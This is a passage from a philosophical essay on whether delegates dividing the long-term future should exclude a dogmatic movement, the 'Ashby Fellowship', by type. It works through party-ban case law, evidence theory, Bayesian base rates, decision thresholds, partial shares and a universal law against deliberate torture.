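In *Noto v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of John Noto, who had chaired the Communist Party in Erie County, New York. Prosecutors had read the jury long passages from the "communist classics" and described a program for placing members in steel and automobile plants. A witness had also testified that Noto said of a local reporter that the time would come to stand such a person against a wall and shoot him. Justice Harlan wrote that teaching the moral necessity of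 violence is different from "preparing a group for violent action." Prosecutors needed evidence of an actual call to violence, strong enough to settle the meaning of ambiguous theory and widespread enough to attribute to the party as a whole. The jury had to judge Noto on the evidence at his own trial rather than on "what may be supposed to be the tenets of the Communist Party."

Harlan said the talk of shooting people showed the party's spite toward its enemies and might indicate what to expect if the party ever came to power. It couldn't support Noto's conviction, because the crime consisted of advocating violence now. But the delegates want to know what a movement would do in power, so such remarks could be useful to them.

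Junius Scales was a senior Communist Party official in the Carolinas. In *Scales v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Harlan, again writing for the majority, began from the principle that "guilt is personal." Prosecutors had to prove that the party advocated violent action to overthrow the government, and that Scales was an active member who knew this and intended the overthrow himself. Otherwise, Harlan noted, the law could punish people who had joined for the party's legitimate aims.

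The evidence against the party was much more specific this time. One witness had learned at a party school in New York that workers must smash the army, the police and the prisons while seizing power. Another described a teacher in Los Angeles who imagined himself carrying a gun and explained that the party would have to collect people's weapons after the revolution. At a school in St. Louis, students pledged to carry out the party's demands even if it meant killing.

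Harlan also wrote that some of the prosecutors' evidence, including Marxist textbooks, official resolutions, secret meetings and sympathy for the Soviet Union, could not prove illegal advocacy by itself, though it could help in combination with other evidence. It was enough to show that teachers called for violent overthrow and that either they gave directions about the illegal acts it would require or members were taking lawful steps specifically meant to make those later acts succeed. A few scattered incidents could be attributed to the party only if people who spoke for it were involved.

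By this standard, the Fellowship's text and its teaching that outsiders deserve to suffer are in the same category as the Marxist textbooks. They would be much more serious if elders were also training members to run a prison.

The two cases covered almost exactly the same years, 1946 to 1954, yet the justices found sufficient proof that the party advocated violence in only one of them, because prosecutors had presented different evidence. A criminal court can tolerate different findings, since each verdict concerns one man. A convention has to reach a single conclusion about the Fellowship, so it would need to gather the evidence itself rather than rule only on what the objector brought.

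Scales had left the party in 1957, before his second trial. He served 15 months of a six-year sentence before President Kennedy commuted it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Scales v. United States (1961)*. One can defend the sentence as punishment for what he had done, but it made no sense as a forecast of his future conduct.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court protected even the advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. That rule suits a country where police can step in later, but it would be of little use to delegates who may have no later chance to intervene and who worry about conduct centuries away.

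### The Welfare Party

European judges have been more willing to act on a forecast. Turkey's Welfare Party won about 22 percent of the vote in the 1995 election and became the largest party in parliament, with 158 seats. Its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, became prime minister in a coalition the next year. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998 for activities against secularism. In *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights found that the dissolution did not violate freedom of association.

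Both sides agreed that nothing in the party's constitution or coalition program was undemocratic, so the case rested on what its leaders and members had said. Erbakan had asked in 1994 whether the change his party sought would come "harmoniously or by bloodshed," and one of his members of parliament had told journalists that he wanted blood to flow. The European judges accepted this kind of evidence because parties hostile to democracy had in the past hidden their aims until they took power. They compared the program with what the leaders did and said, and asked whether the danger was imminent enough, whether the speeches could be attributed to the party, and whether together they clearly showed that the party wanted an undemocratic society.

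The judges also held that a state does not have to wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its policy if the danger is already well established. An opinion poll in January 1997 had suggested that Refah might win 67 percent of the vote in about four years. They admitted that polls are uncertain, but thought the party had a real chance of governing alone.

Refah replied that prosecutors had taken remarks out of context and given no warning to a party of four million members. It had expelled three members of parliament whose speeches were part of the case. The expulsions came after the prosecutor had applied to dissolve the party, when any party would have had a reason to make them, so they were weak evidence of a willingness to correct mistakes.

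The speeches were also open to more than one reading. Erbakan wanted Turks to choose among several legal systems, so that a Muslim could marry before a mufti and a Christian in church, and he called this freedom of religion. The Turkish judges saw a plan to divide citizens by faith as a step toward theocracy. His own words did not settle what he would do, and judges disagreed about the party's dissolution. Three of the seven who first heard the case in Strasbourg dissented, although all 17 in the Grand Chamber later found for Turkey, as ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* recounts.

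Later events provide an imperfect check on the forecast. Former Refah politicians, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded the Justice and Development Party in 2001 and won the national election in November 2002, three months before the Grand Chamber's judgment. They did not replace Turkish law with sharia, but Erdoğan's critics accuse him of jailing opponents and bringing the courts under his control. Whether this vindicates the judges depends on which harm they were predicting and on whether the new party shared the old one's value system, which its founders denied.

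### Germany's communists and neo-Nazis

Germany's constitution allows its highest court to ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order." According to *12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil*, the authorities had applied for a ban five times by 2017 and succeeded twice, against the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956. The KPD had won only 2.2 percent of the vote in 1953. The judges held that its aims and its active struggle for them were enough to ban it, even if it had no prospect of achieving them in the foreseeable future.

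The Bundesverfassungsgericht gave up that last point in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), on the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). It found that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people and was working systematically toward one. But the party had about 5,000 members, had received 1.3 percent of the vote in the 2013 federal election, and had no seats in the federal parliament or any state parliament. The court now required specific and weighty indications that success was at least possible, and it refused the ban because it found none.

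The judges looked for the party's real aims, not just those in its program, and were willing to infer them from speeches, training materials and the writers the party treated as authorities. They were stricter about whose conduct counted. A party is responsible for its leaders' conduct, but it is responsible for an ordinary member's political acts only if it approved or condoned them. For sympathizers outside the party, it is usually responsible only if it influenced or approved their acts. The applicants had argued that a party could be responsible for crimes committed in a political climate it had helped to create, but the judges wanted a more specific link.

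The application also included an expert opinion on how closely the NPD resembled the historical Nazis, which may be the closest any court has come to the objector's argument. The Bundesverfassungsgericht treated the resemblance as evidence of the party's aims, particularly where members glorified the Nazis or played down their crimes, but held that resemblance alone does not justify a ban. The judges reasoned that racism and the leader principle, which gives one man unlimited authority, are incompatible with human dignity and democracy, so a party that shares those principles probably has unconstitutional aims. This was more than a base rate, because the inference relied on the content of the principles and not on how many parties of this type had committed atrocities.

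The Fellowship has fewer members than the NPD had, and a German court would hardly consider it capable of overthrowing a government. That weakness is a good reason not to ban it today. But the delegates are deciding whether to make it stronger, and its present weakness is not evidence of what its members would do if their share were large enough that they were no longer weak.

Unlike the NPD, Alternative for Germany (AfD) could not be called too weak to succeed, because it won 20.8 percent of the vote in the federal election of February 2025. A case against it under the NPD test would therefore depend mainly on its aims and on which members speak for it. Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as right-wing extremist in May 2025, then suspended the label while a court in Cologne considered the party's challenge. Only the government and the two chambers of parliament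 can apply for a ban, and none of them had done so by the end of 2025.

Gathering evidence about a movement's real aims can also require informers, who may taint it. Justice Black agreed that Noto's conviction should be overturned, but noted that requiring current proof of the party's policies practically required the government to keep a permanent staff of informers. Germany's first attempt to ban the NPD collapsed in 2003 because there were paid informants in the party's leadership. In 2017, the judges insisted that the state withdraw informants from the party's executive during the proceedings and that the case not depend on material informants had helped write. A convention that planted spies on the Fellowship's farms would face the same problem. It might learn what the elders say in private, but if a spy had urged them to say it, the evidence would reflect the spy's opinions. Open inspection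 avoids this problem, although people behave better in front of inspectors.

### Is individualized evidence statistical too?

Some writers doubt that the delegates would avoid relying on statistics by asking about the Fellowship itself. In *A Ride on the Blue Bus*, a draft for his 2003 book on generalizations, Schauer argues that evidence about a particular case also depends on what usually happens in other cases. He imagines a blind passenger in Betty Smith's car who testifies that he heard a bus. We believe him because most sounds of that kind have come from buses. Schauer thinks eyesight works the same way, though sighted people rarely notice, and concludes that "all evidence is in the final analysis probabilistic."

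Testimony can also be less reliable than a statistic. Suppose Smith had seen the words "Rapid Transit" on a foggy night, from 300 feet, after losing her glasses. A court that refused to let a jury consider the bus timetable would probably have let it hear her testimony. Schauer also uses an example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which 85 percent of a town's taxis are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. In 100 such accidents, she would correctly call 12 blue taxis blue and mistakenly call 17 green taxis blue, so when she says "blue," the taxi is green about 59 percent of the time.

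Schauer's point applies to every kind of evidence about the Fellowship. Suppose a former member reports that the elders talk privately about punishing outsiders. A delegate may believe her because people usually tell the truth about such things, or doubt her because people who leave a movement often resent it. Either way, he relies on how other witnesses have behaved.

One answer comes from the sensitivity account. If the elders had never talked that way, the former member would probably not have said they did, but the 80 percent rate for dogmatic systems would be the same. Schauer's argument doesn't remove this difference, because a report can depend on the facts without being certain. But both kinds of evidence are still probabilistic, and the judges in Smith's case seemed to want more than that.

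Kotsoglou replies to Schauer that the demand for specific evidence rests on respect for personal autonomy, not on accuracy. He recalls that Martin Latsis, a senior officer in the early Soviet secret police, told interrogators not to look for evidence that a prisoner had opposed the Soviets in word or deed, but to ask about his class, origin, education and profession, and to decide his fate on that basis. Few people would object to this method only because Latsis's figures might be wrong. Kotsoglou's reply is strongest when somebody is assigning guilt, though, and anyone who relies on it has to accept that demanding specific evidence may reduce accuracy somewhat.

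A simpler reply is that a base rate is the same for every member of the type, so it cannot help anyone tell the harmless ones from the rest. Evidence about what a particular movement teaches or does can help, even though its value depends on generalizations, so a delegate who cares only about accuracy has a reason to want it. On this view, a piece of evidence should be judged by how much more often it would turn up with a harmless system than with a destructive one, whether or not it relies on statistics.

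### What forty peaceful years are worth

Bayes' theorem shows how to combine such evidence with a base rate. Suppose the objector accepts that his sample contains too many ruthless movements that seized power, and lowers his rate for type T from 80 to 60 percent. Suppose also that 80 percent of the harmless systems of this type would have been peaceful while they were weak, but only 20 percent of the destructive ones. A peaceful record is then four times likelier if the system is harmless. These are the results for 100 systems, with all the figures invented:

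| | Peaceful while weak | Violent while weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would cause mass suffering in power | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Would not | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The Fellowship is one of the 44 peaceful systems, 12 of which are destructive, so its probability of causing mass suffering is 12/44, or about 27 percent. The calculation is shorter with odds. A 60 percent probability of harm means odds of 3 to 2. Evidence that is four times as likely if the system is harmless divides those odds by four, which gives odds of 3 to 8, or a probability of 3/11.

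The base rate still matters. If the objector kept his original probability of 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, the same evidence would lower it only to 50 percent. A delegate who ignored the type would make the same mistake as someone who believed the taxi witness without asking how many taxis were green.

The objector will probably dispute the factor of four. If destructive movements are nearly always peaceful until they gain power, forty peaceful years are very weak evidence. Suppose 60 percent of the destructive systems had been peaceful while weak, instead of 20 percent. Then 36 destructive systems and 32 harmless ones would have a peaceful record, and the probability that the Fellowship is destructive would be about 53 percent. If the share were 80 percent for both kinds, the probability would stay at 60 percent.

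But he can't treat violent conduct as damning while giving peaceful conduct no weight. In the table, a violent record raises the probability to 48/56, or about 86 percent, only because destructive systems are violent more often. For the same reason, a peaceful record must lower it. Likewise, if discovering secret orders to punish outsiders would make the delegates more afraid of the Fellowship, a thorough search that found none should make them less afraid. How much less depends on how likely the search was to find such orders if they existed.

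The delegates could also count the same fact twice. Suppose members vow never to bear arms, and the vow is also four times likelier with a harmless system. If the vow were independent of the peaceful record, the delegates could divide the odds by four again, and the probability would fall from 27 to under 9 percent. But people who vow not to fight are usually peaceful, so the vow and the record overlap, and the true figure would lie somewhere in between. Similarly, if the objector's 60 percent came only from movements that had been peaceful before they ruled, it would already take the forty years into account, so the delegates shouldn't lower it again.

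The factor of four is itself a statistic, as Schauer would point out. To find its real value, historians would need to identify movements of this type while they were still weak, record whether they were peaceful, and see what those that gained power did with it. Some destructive movements gave plenty of warning. Nazi stormtroopers, for example, were beating people in the streets for a decade before Hitler became chancellor. The Puritans who sailed to Massachusetts gave much less warning. Nobody appears to have counted which was more typical, so it is unclear whether the Fellowship's record deserves a factor of four or hardly any weight.

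## How probable must the harm be, and must exclusion be all or nothing?

The probability that the Ashby Fellowship would cause mass suffering in power is about 27 percent if its forty peaceful years count heavily in its favor, and stays at 60 percent if they count for nothing. What the delegates should do also depends on how bad it would be to exclude a system that would not have caused mass suffering, and how bad it would be to give a share to one that goes on to cause it.

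### Weighing the two mistakes

Decision theory has a standard way to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that a system would cause mass suffering if it had a share, and let R be the cost of a wrongful inclusion divided by the cost of a wrongful exclusion. If a wrongful exclusion costs 1, a wrongful inclusion costs R. Excluding the system is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of exclusion is 1 − p. The expected cost of inclusion is p × R. Exclusion is therefore the cheaper choice when

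p × R > 1 − p

which is the same as

p > 1 / (1 + R)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, as in most civil cases. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. On that view, R is 1/10 and the threshold is about 0.91. If a wrongful inclusion is 999 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the threshold falls to 0.001.

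The ratio matters at least as much as the probability. In the earlier example of 100 value systems, 32 of the 40 dogmatic systems caused mass suffering, and so did eight of the other 60. Delegates who knew only whether each system was dogmatic could exclude none of the systems, only the dogmatic ones, or all 100. The table gives the total loss under each policy.

| Policy | Wrongful exclusions | Wrongful inclusions | Cost if R = 1/10 | Cost if R = 1 | Cost if R = 999 |
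|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude nobody | 0 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 39,960 |
| Exclude dogmatic systems | 8 | 8 | 8.8 | 16 | 8,000 |
| Exclude everyone | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Each policy has the lowest expected loss at one of the three ratios. Any ratio above 6.5, far less than 999, is enough to justify excluding everyone, because the rate among the undogmatic systems is about 13 percent.

### When every system fails the test

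Someone could defend a ratio of 999 or more, because the Fellowship has 3,000 members and a cruel system with advanced technology might torture billions. But almost every system has at least a one in 1,000 chance of causing mass suffering at some point, probably including the delegates' own.

The delegates could not show from history that a system was safe enough, even if it was. Suppose 100 systems of some type had governed and none had caused mass suffering. With the usual 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. The delegates would need about 3,000 harmless cases in a row to lower that limit to 0.1 percent, and there haven't been enough governments.

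This is a serious limit on base rates, but giving them up would not solve the problem, because the formula applies wherever p comes from. To lower the probability from 60 percent to 0.1 percent, the delegates would need evidence about 1,500 times as likely to come from a harmless system as from a destructive one. The Fellowship's forty peaceful years were at most four times as likely to come from a harmless system.

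The delegates also should not lower the ratio merely because they dislike the result. If they think a wrongful inclusion is 999 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, they should say so and look for the mistake elsewhere.

The most obvious mistake is to assume that exclusion is safe. Somebody else will control whatever the Fellowship doesn't get, and that system may also cause mass suffering. Let q be the probability that it would. Excluding the Fellowship now has an expected cost of 1 − p plus q × R, so exclusion is cheaper only when

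p > (1 + q × R) / (1 + R)

With R at 999 and q at 2 percent, the threshold is about 2.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The Fellowship, at 27 percent, would still lose its share, but a system with a 1 percent chance of causing mass suffering would now keep its share. In effect, if the ratio is very large, the delegates should give everything to whichever system is safest, which each will probably believe is their own. The corrected rule no longer excludes everyone, but it could leave one system in charge of the entire future based on small differences between probabilities that nobody can measure.

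### What a wrongful exclusion costs

Wrongly excluding a group also harms people outside it, who lose the chance to trade with its members. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much well-being as possible. (Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-term future.) If the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, each side gets nearly everything it cares about. If the utilitarians were excluded, they would lose almost everything they care about, and the majority would gain almost nothing.

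The Fellowship may be even easier to satisfy, since its members want to own very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving at least a small fraction of all resources to views that need little to be satisfied, partly because nobody can be sure which moral view is correct. If only a few systems have power, the correct one is less likely to be among them.

Some of the losses would fall on third parties. Most people might care little about the welfare of digital minds, for example, but agree to protect them if a minority offered something in return. If the delegates had excluded the minority, nobody would make the offer. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that under majority rule, a majority can ban things that it values little but a minority prizes.

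These gains are not always available. Two groups that want as many resources as possible, each for its own very specific purpose, may have little to offer each other. Similar groups can also be poor trading partners. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but have different gods, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect either of them to gain more from a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

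A different kind of loss occurs only when the delegates exclude many systems at once. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* is about goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, and places almost no value on other people's simulations. If a galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 to each person, someone acting alone builds simulations worth 1,000 to them. If everyone agrees to build the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of it, worth 1,000,000.

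Suppose a convention excludes most of these people and divides their galaxies among the rest. With 200,000 owners left, they still do best by building the shared good. With 500 left, each owns 2,000 galaxies. Filling them with his own simulations is worth 2,000,000 to him, twice as much as a million galaxies of the shared good, so the owners stop building it. In this example, excluding one more person usually makes no difference to the others, but excluding nearly everyone ends the cooperation. The threshold formula leaves out this effect because it is applied to each system separately, with a fixed loss for each mistake.

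Forethought notes limits to the example. Everyone would prefer to let the others pay for the shared good, so somebody would probably have to tax them. Some people may also spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on moral causes whatever they get for it, so cooperation wouldn't persuade them to spend more. The shared goal could also be bad, such as sadism. If most of the owners wanted a hell for the wicked, cooperation would help them build a bigger one, and excluding some of them might be better.

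Exclusion can also start a fight. The rivals in Tomasik's example compromise only because each side expects to do better by compromising than by fighting. A faction with no share to lose has less reason to keep the peace. But this is a reason to include a movement only if it is able and willing to fight, and the Fellowship's members have vowed never to bear arms, so delegates who thought only about avoiding war would give a share to a violent movement and nothing to the Fellowship.

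### A thousand spectators at once

The rodeo shows what happens when a court applies one threshold to a whole group. With a threshold of one half, all 1,000 spectators are held liable, including the 499 who paid. If the court instead rejects every claim, it wrongly lets off the 501 who climbed the fence. Holding everyone liable seemed very unjust to Cohen, but it makes two fewer mistakes than rejecting every claim. With two more paying spectators, the same threshold would make nobody liable.

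The court could avoid this jump by making each spectator pay 50.1 percent of the admission price. The organizers would then collect the price of 501 tickets, exactly what the crowd owes them. But every honest spectator would pay about half the price a second time, and every gatecrasher would get in for about half price. These overpayments and underpayments add up to the price of about 500 tickets, compared with 499 if everyone pays in full, so the individual payments would be no more accurate.

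Courts have divided damages this way when victims would otherwise have received nothing, as with the women whose mothers had taken DES. Justice Mosk (1980) wrote the majority opinion in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the court decided by four votes to three. Under its rule, known as market-share liability, a company that sold 20 percent of the DES pays 20 percent of a victim's damages.

This makes sense because the same companies face many similar claims. If 1,000 women each win $100,000, a company with a fifth of the market pays $20 million in all. That would fully compensate 200 women, roughly the number its own pills injured. A company could also escape liability by proving that it couldn't have made the pills in question. One of the original defendants did so by showing that it began making DES only after the plaintiff was born.

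Proportional liability works for Sindell because a dollar is worth the same to her whichever company pays it. It doesn't carry over to value systems, because it matters a great deal who controls a planet. Suppose ten systems of type T each have an 80 percent chance of causing mass suffering, and the delegates give each one a fifth of a normal share. They hand out two shares in total, the same as if they had given full shares to only the two systems expected to be harmless. But the eight expected to be destructive hold 80 percent of that total.

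Even for a single defendant, multiplying the damages by the probability of liability can increase the expected error. Kaye, in *The Limits of the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard*, uses statistical decision theory to compare this approach with the usual rule. Suppose the bus company is 80 percent likely to be responsible for damages of $1,000. If it pays in full, as the usual rule requires, there is a 20 percent chance that it pays $1,000 too much, so the expected error is $200. If it pays $800, there is an 80 percent chance that it pays $200 too little and a 20 percent chance that it pays $800 too much. Each possibility contributes $160, so the expected error is $320.

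The result changes if large errors are disproportionately bad. Suppose the harm of an error grows with its square, so that taking $1,000 from an innocent company is four times as bad as taking $500. If a $1,000 error counts as 1 unit of harm, the usual rule has an expected harm of 0.2 and the discounted payment has one of 0.16. So the case for division depends on whether one large mistake is worse than several smaller ones of the same total size. It might be for value systems, since a movement can carry on with half of what it wanted but may not survive with nothing.

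### Would a smaller share be safer?

Giving a doubtful system a reduced share is never the best choice if the harm it could do with a share and the good it would lose without one are both proportional to the share's size. If the expected harm from a full share is less than the expected loss from exclusion, the same is true of each part of the share, so the delegates should give the whole. If the expected harm is greater, each part adds more expected harm than good, so they should give none.

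A reduced share is better when a small amount gives the members most of what they want. Suppose a valley amounts to 1 percent of a full share but gives the Fellowship 90 percent of the benefit. Suppose also that the possible harm is proportional to the size of the share, and that the Fellowship is 27 percent likely to be destructive. If wrongly excluding it altogether costs 100, these are the expected costs of three decisions:

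| Decision | Expected cost if R = 10 | Expected cost if R = 999 |
|---|---|---|
| No share | 73 | 73 |
| The valley | 10 | 280 |
| A full share | 273 | 27,245 |

If a wrongful inclusion is ten times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the valley is by far the best choice, but the Fellowship would be excluded if the only options were a full share and nothing. The valley remains better than nothing until the ratio reaches about 240, beyond which even 1 percent of the harm is too much.

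The table is based on the assumption that a hundredth of the resources does a hundredth of the harm. The fanaticism essay disputes the idea that a small share is reassuring. The three states it considers clearly fanatical contain only about 2 percent of the world's population, which limits the damage they can do today. But 1 percent of the accessible universe would include millions of galaxies, and the essay warns that fanatics who controlled that much could cause astronomical suffering.

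A small share is also less reassuring because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than any good things that would make up for them. If a galaxy full of torment is 100 times as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good, a system that fills 1 percent of all galaxies with torment cancels out everything good in the other 99 percent.

Someone with a small share could also use it to make threats. A person who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. He may carry out the threat if they refuse, and if they agree, he ends up with more than his original share and the delegates' division has failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice.

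So the percentage matters less than what the members could do with their share. A valley where 3,000 people farm is a small risk because neighbors can see what happens there and could intervene. A remote planet with the technology to create new minds might be an enormous risk, even if it were a much smaller fraction of the available planets than the valley is of Earth's farmland.

### Inspecting before deciding

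The delegates could use base rates only to decide whom to investigate. Nobody seems to have worked out such a rule for value systems, but doctors follow one when they screen for cancer. After a worrying mammogram, they do a biopsy before deciding whether to remove the breast.

The threshold formula applies to inspections too. A needless inspection takes some of a harmless system's time and privacy, but missing a destructive system is far worse. If it is 999 times as bad, the delegates should inspect every system with more than a 0.1 percent chance of causing mass suffering, including their own. This threshold is reasonable for inspection, though it was absurd for exclusion. Base rates would then determine only which systems the inspectors visit first and how long they stay.

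Inspecting every system would also avoid biased findings. If inspectors visited only dogmatic systems, they would miss the eight destructive systems in the example that were not dogmatic. They would also find misconduct only among dogmatic systems, just as police who search only one neighborhood find crime only there. Later delegates might then take these findings as proof that the type was worse than they had thought.

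An inspection is useful only if its result could change the decision. Suppose inspectors correctly judge 90 percent of both harmless and destructive systems. Among the 40 dogmatic systems, they would wrongly clear about three of the 32 destructive ones and wrongly condemn about one of the eight harmless ones. That is about four mistakes, whereas the delegates would make eight by excluding all 40 without inspecting them. If the inspectors are right only 80 percent of the time, they also make eight mistakes, so inspecting the systems is no more accurate than excluding them all.

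Inspectors have to be much more accurate if a wrongful inclusion is much worse than a wrongful exclusion. About 31 percent of the dogmatic systems that pass an inspection that is right 90 percent of the time are still destructive. If a wrongful inclusion is ten times as bad as a wrongful exclusion, the threshold for exclusion is about a 9 percent chance that a system is destructive, so the delegates would have to exclude even the systems that passed. Inspectors would need to be right nearly 98 percent of the time to change that decision. If they aren't, harmless movements would appear to get a hearing, but nothing they could show would prevent their exclusion. The delegates should then improve the inspections or use them to decide on something less drastic than exclusion.

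### A law about conduct

The fanaticism essay suggests a less drastic measure, a universal law against deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. The essay says this law could be the most important provision in a founding charter for the long-term future, and compares it with the ban on human rights violations that international courts and institutions already try to enforce.

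Such a law restricts what everyone may do and leaves membership open. The delegates wouldn't have to decide which type the Fellowship belongs to. The law doesn't burden its members unless they torture someone, in which case they lose their protection because of their own acts. It also gives a violent movement a reason to change, which exclusion by type does not.

The law makes the harm less likely, and so raises the base rate that would justify exclusion. Forecasts are still necessary, because the law might fail. Suppose enforcement would stop nine in ten of the systems that set out to cause mass suffering. The Fellowship's probability would fall from 27 percent to 2.7 percent. Even the objector's original 80 percent would fall to 8 percent, below the threshold of about 9 percent for a ratio of ten. This assumes that the law is as effective against determined systems as against careless ones,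 and it covers only deliberate cruelty, not famines caused by incompetence.

Enforcement would be hardest where it matters most. Tomasik imagines a congress at the center of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, even if they traveled as signals at the speed of light. A report of torture there would take as long to reach the congress, and an order to stop would take as long to get back. The victims could suffer for 110 million years before the order arrived, and the torturers might ignore it. Future weapons may also favor defenders, letting even a weak system hold off everyone else, much as nuclear weapons help to protect North Korea today.

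Settlers would therefore have to accept enforcement before they left. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad. Settlers might agree, for example, to depend on machines that wouldn't help them torture anyone. But MacAskill and Moorhouse say it isn't obvious that every party would accept a legal system able to prevent the worst threats, or that such a system would last. If settlers refused such machines, that would at least be evidence about their particular value system, although some might refuse because they didn't trust whoever had built the machines.

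The other objection is that every important word in the law is open to dispute. If "deliberately" covers suffering that people knowingly cause for cheap meat, most of today's societies would break the law, since factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. The law would permit factory farms on every planet if the word covers only suffering that people want for its own sake. Deep ecologists have a similar problem, because animals inevitably suffer in the wild ecosystems they want to preserve. A broad definition would effectively exclude them by forbidding the only thing they want to do with their share.

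The word "involuntary" is no easier to apply. An ascetic may choose to fast until it hurts, but his children didn't choose to be born into the Fellowship. A movement that believes in punishment could also accept the law and then insist that the wicked had chosen their punishment.

If such movements help to write the law, they may demand an exception for punishment. In the survey on eternal punishment, a sizable minority in each country gave answers that suggest they might want one. Requiring a large majority for every clause would make it harder for the movements to add an exception, but easier for them to block the law altogether. Keeping them out of the drafting would exclude them from at least one important decision, and the delegates would again need grounds for that.

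A narrower exclusion of this kind is still much easier to justify than a complete one. The Fellowship could keep its valley and its vote on everything else, and lose only the power to weaken a single rule. The fairest way to do this would be to take that power away from everyone, much as Germany's constitution prevents any majority from amending its guarantee of human dignity. But the delegates would then have written a text that nobody may revise, which is one of the things the objector criticizes the Fellowship for.
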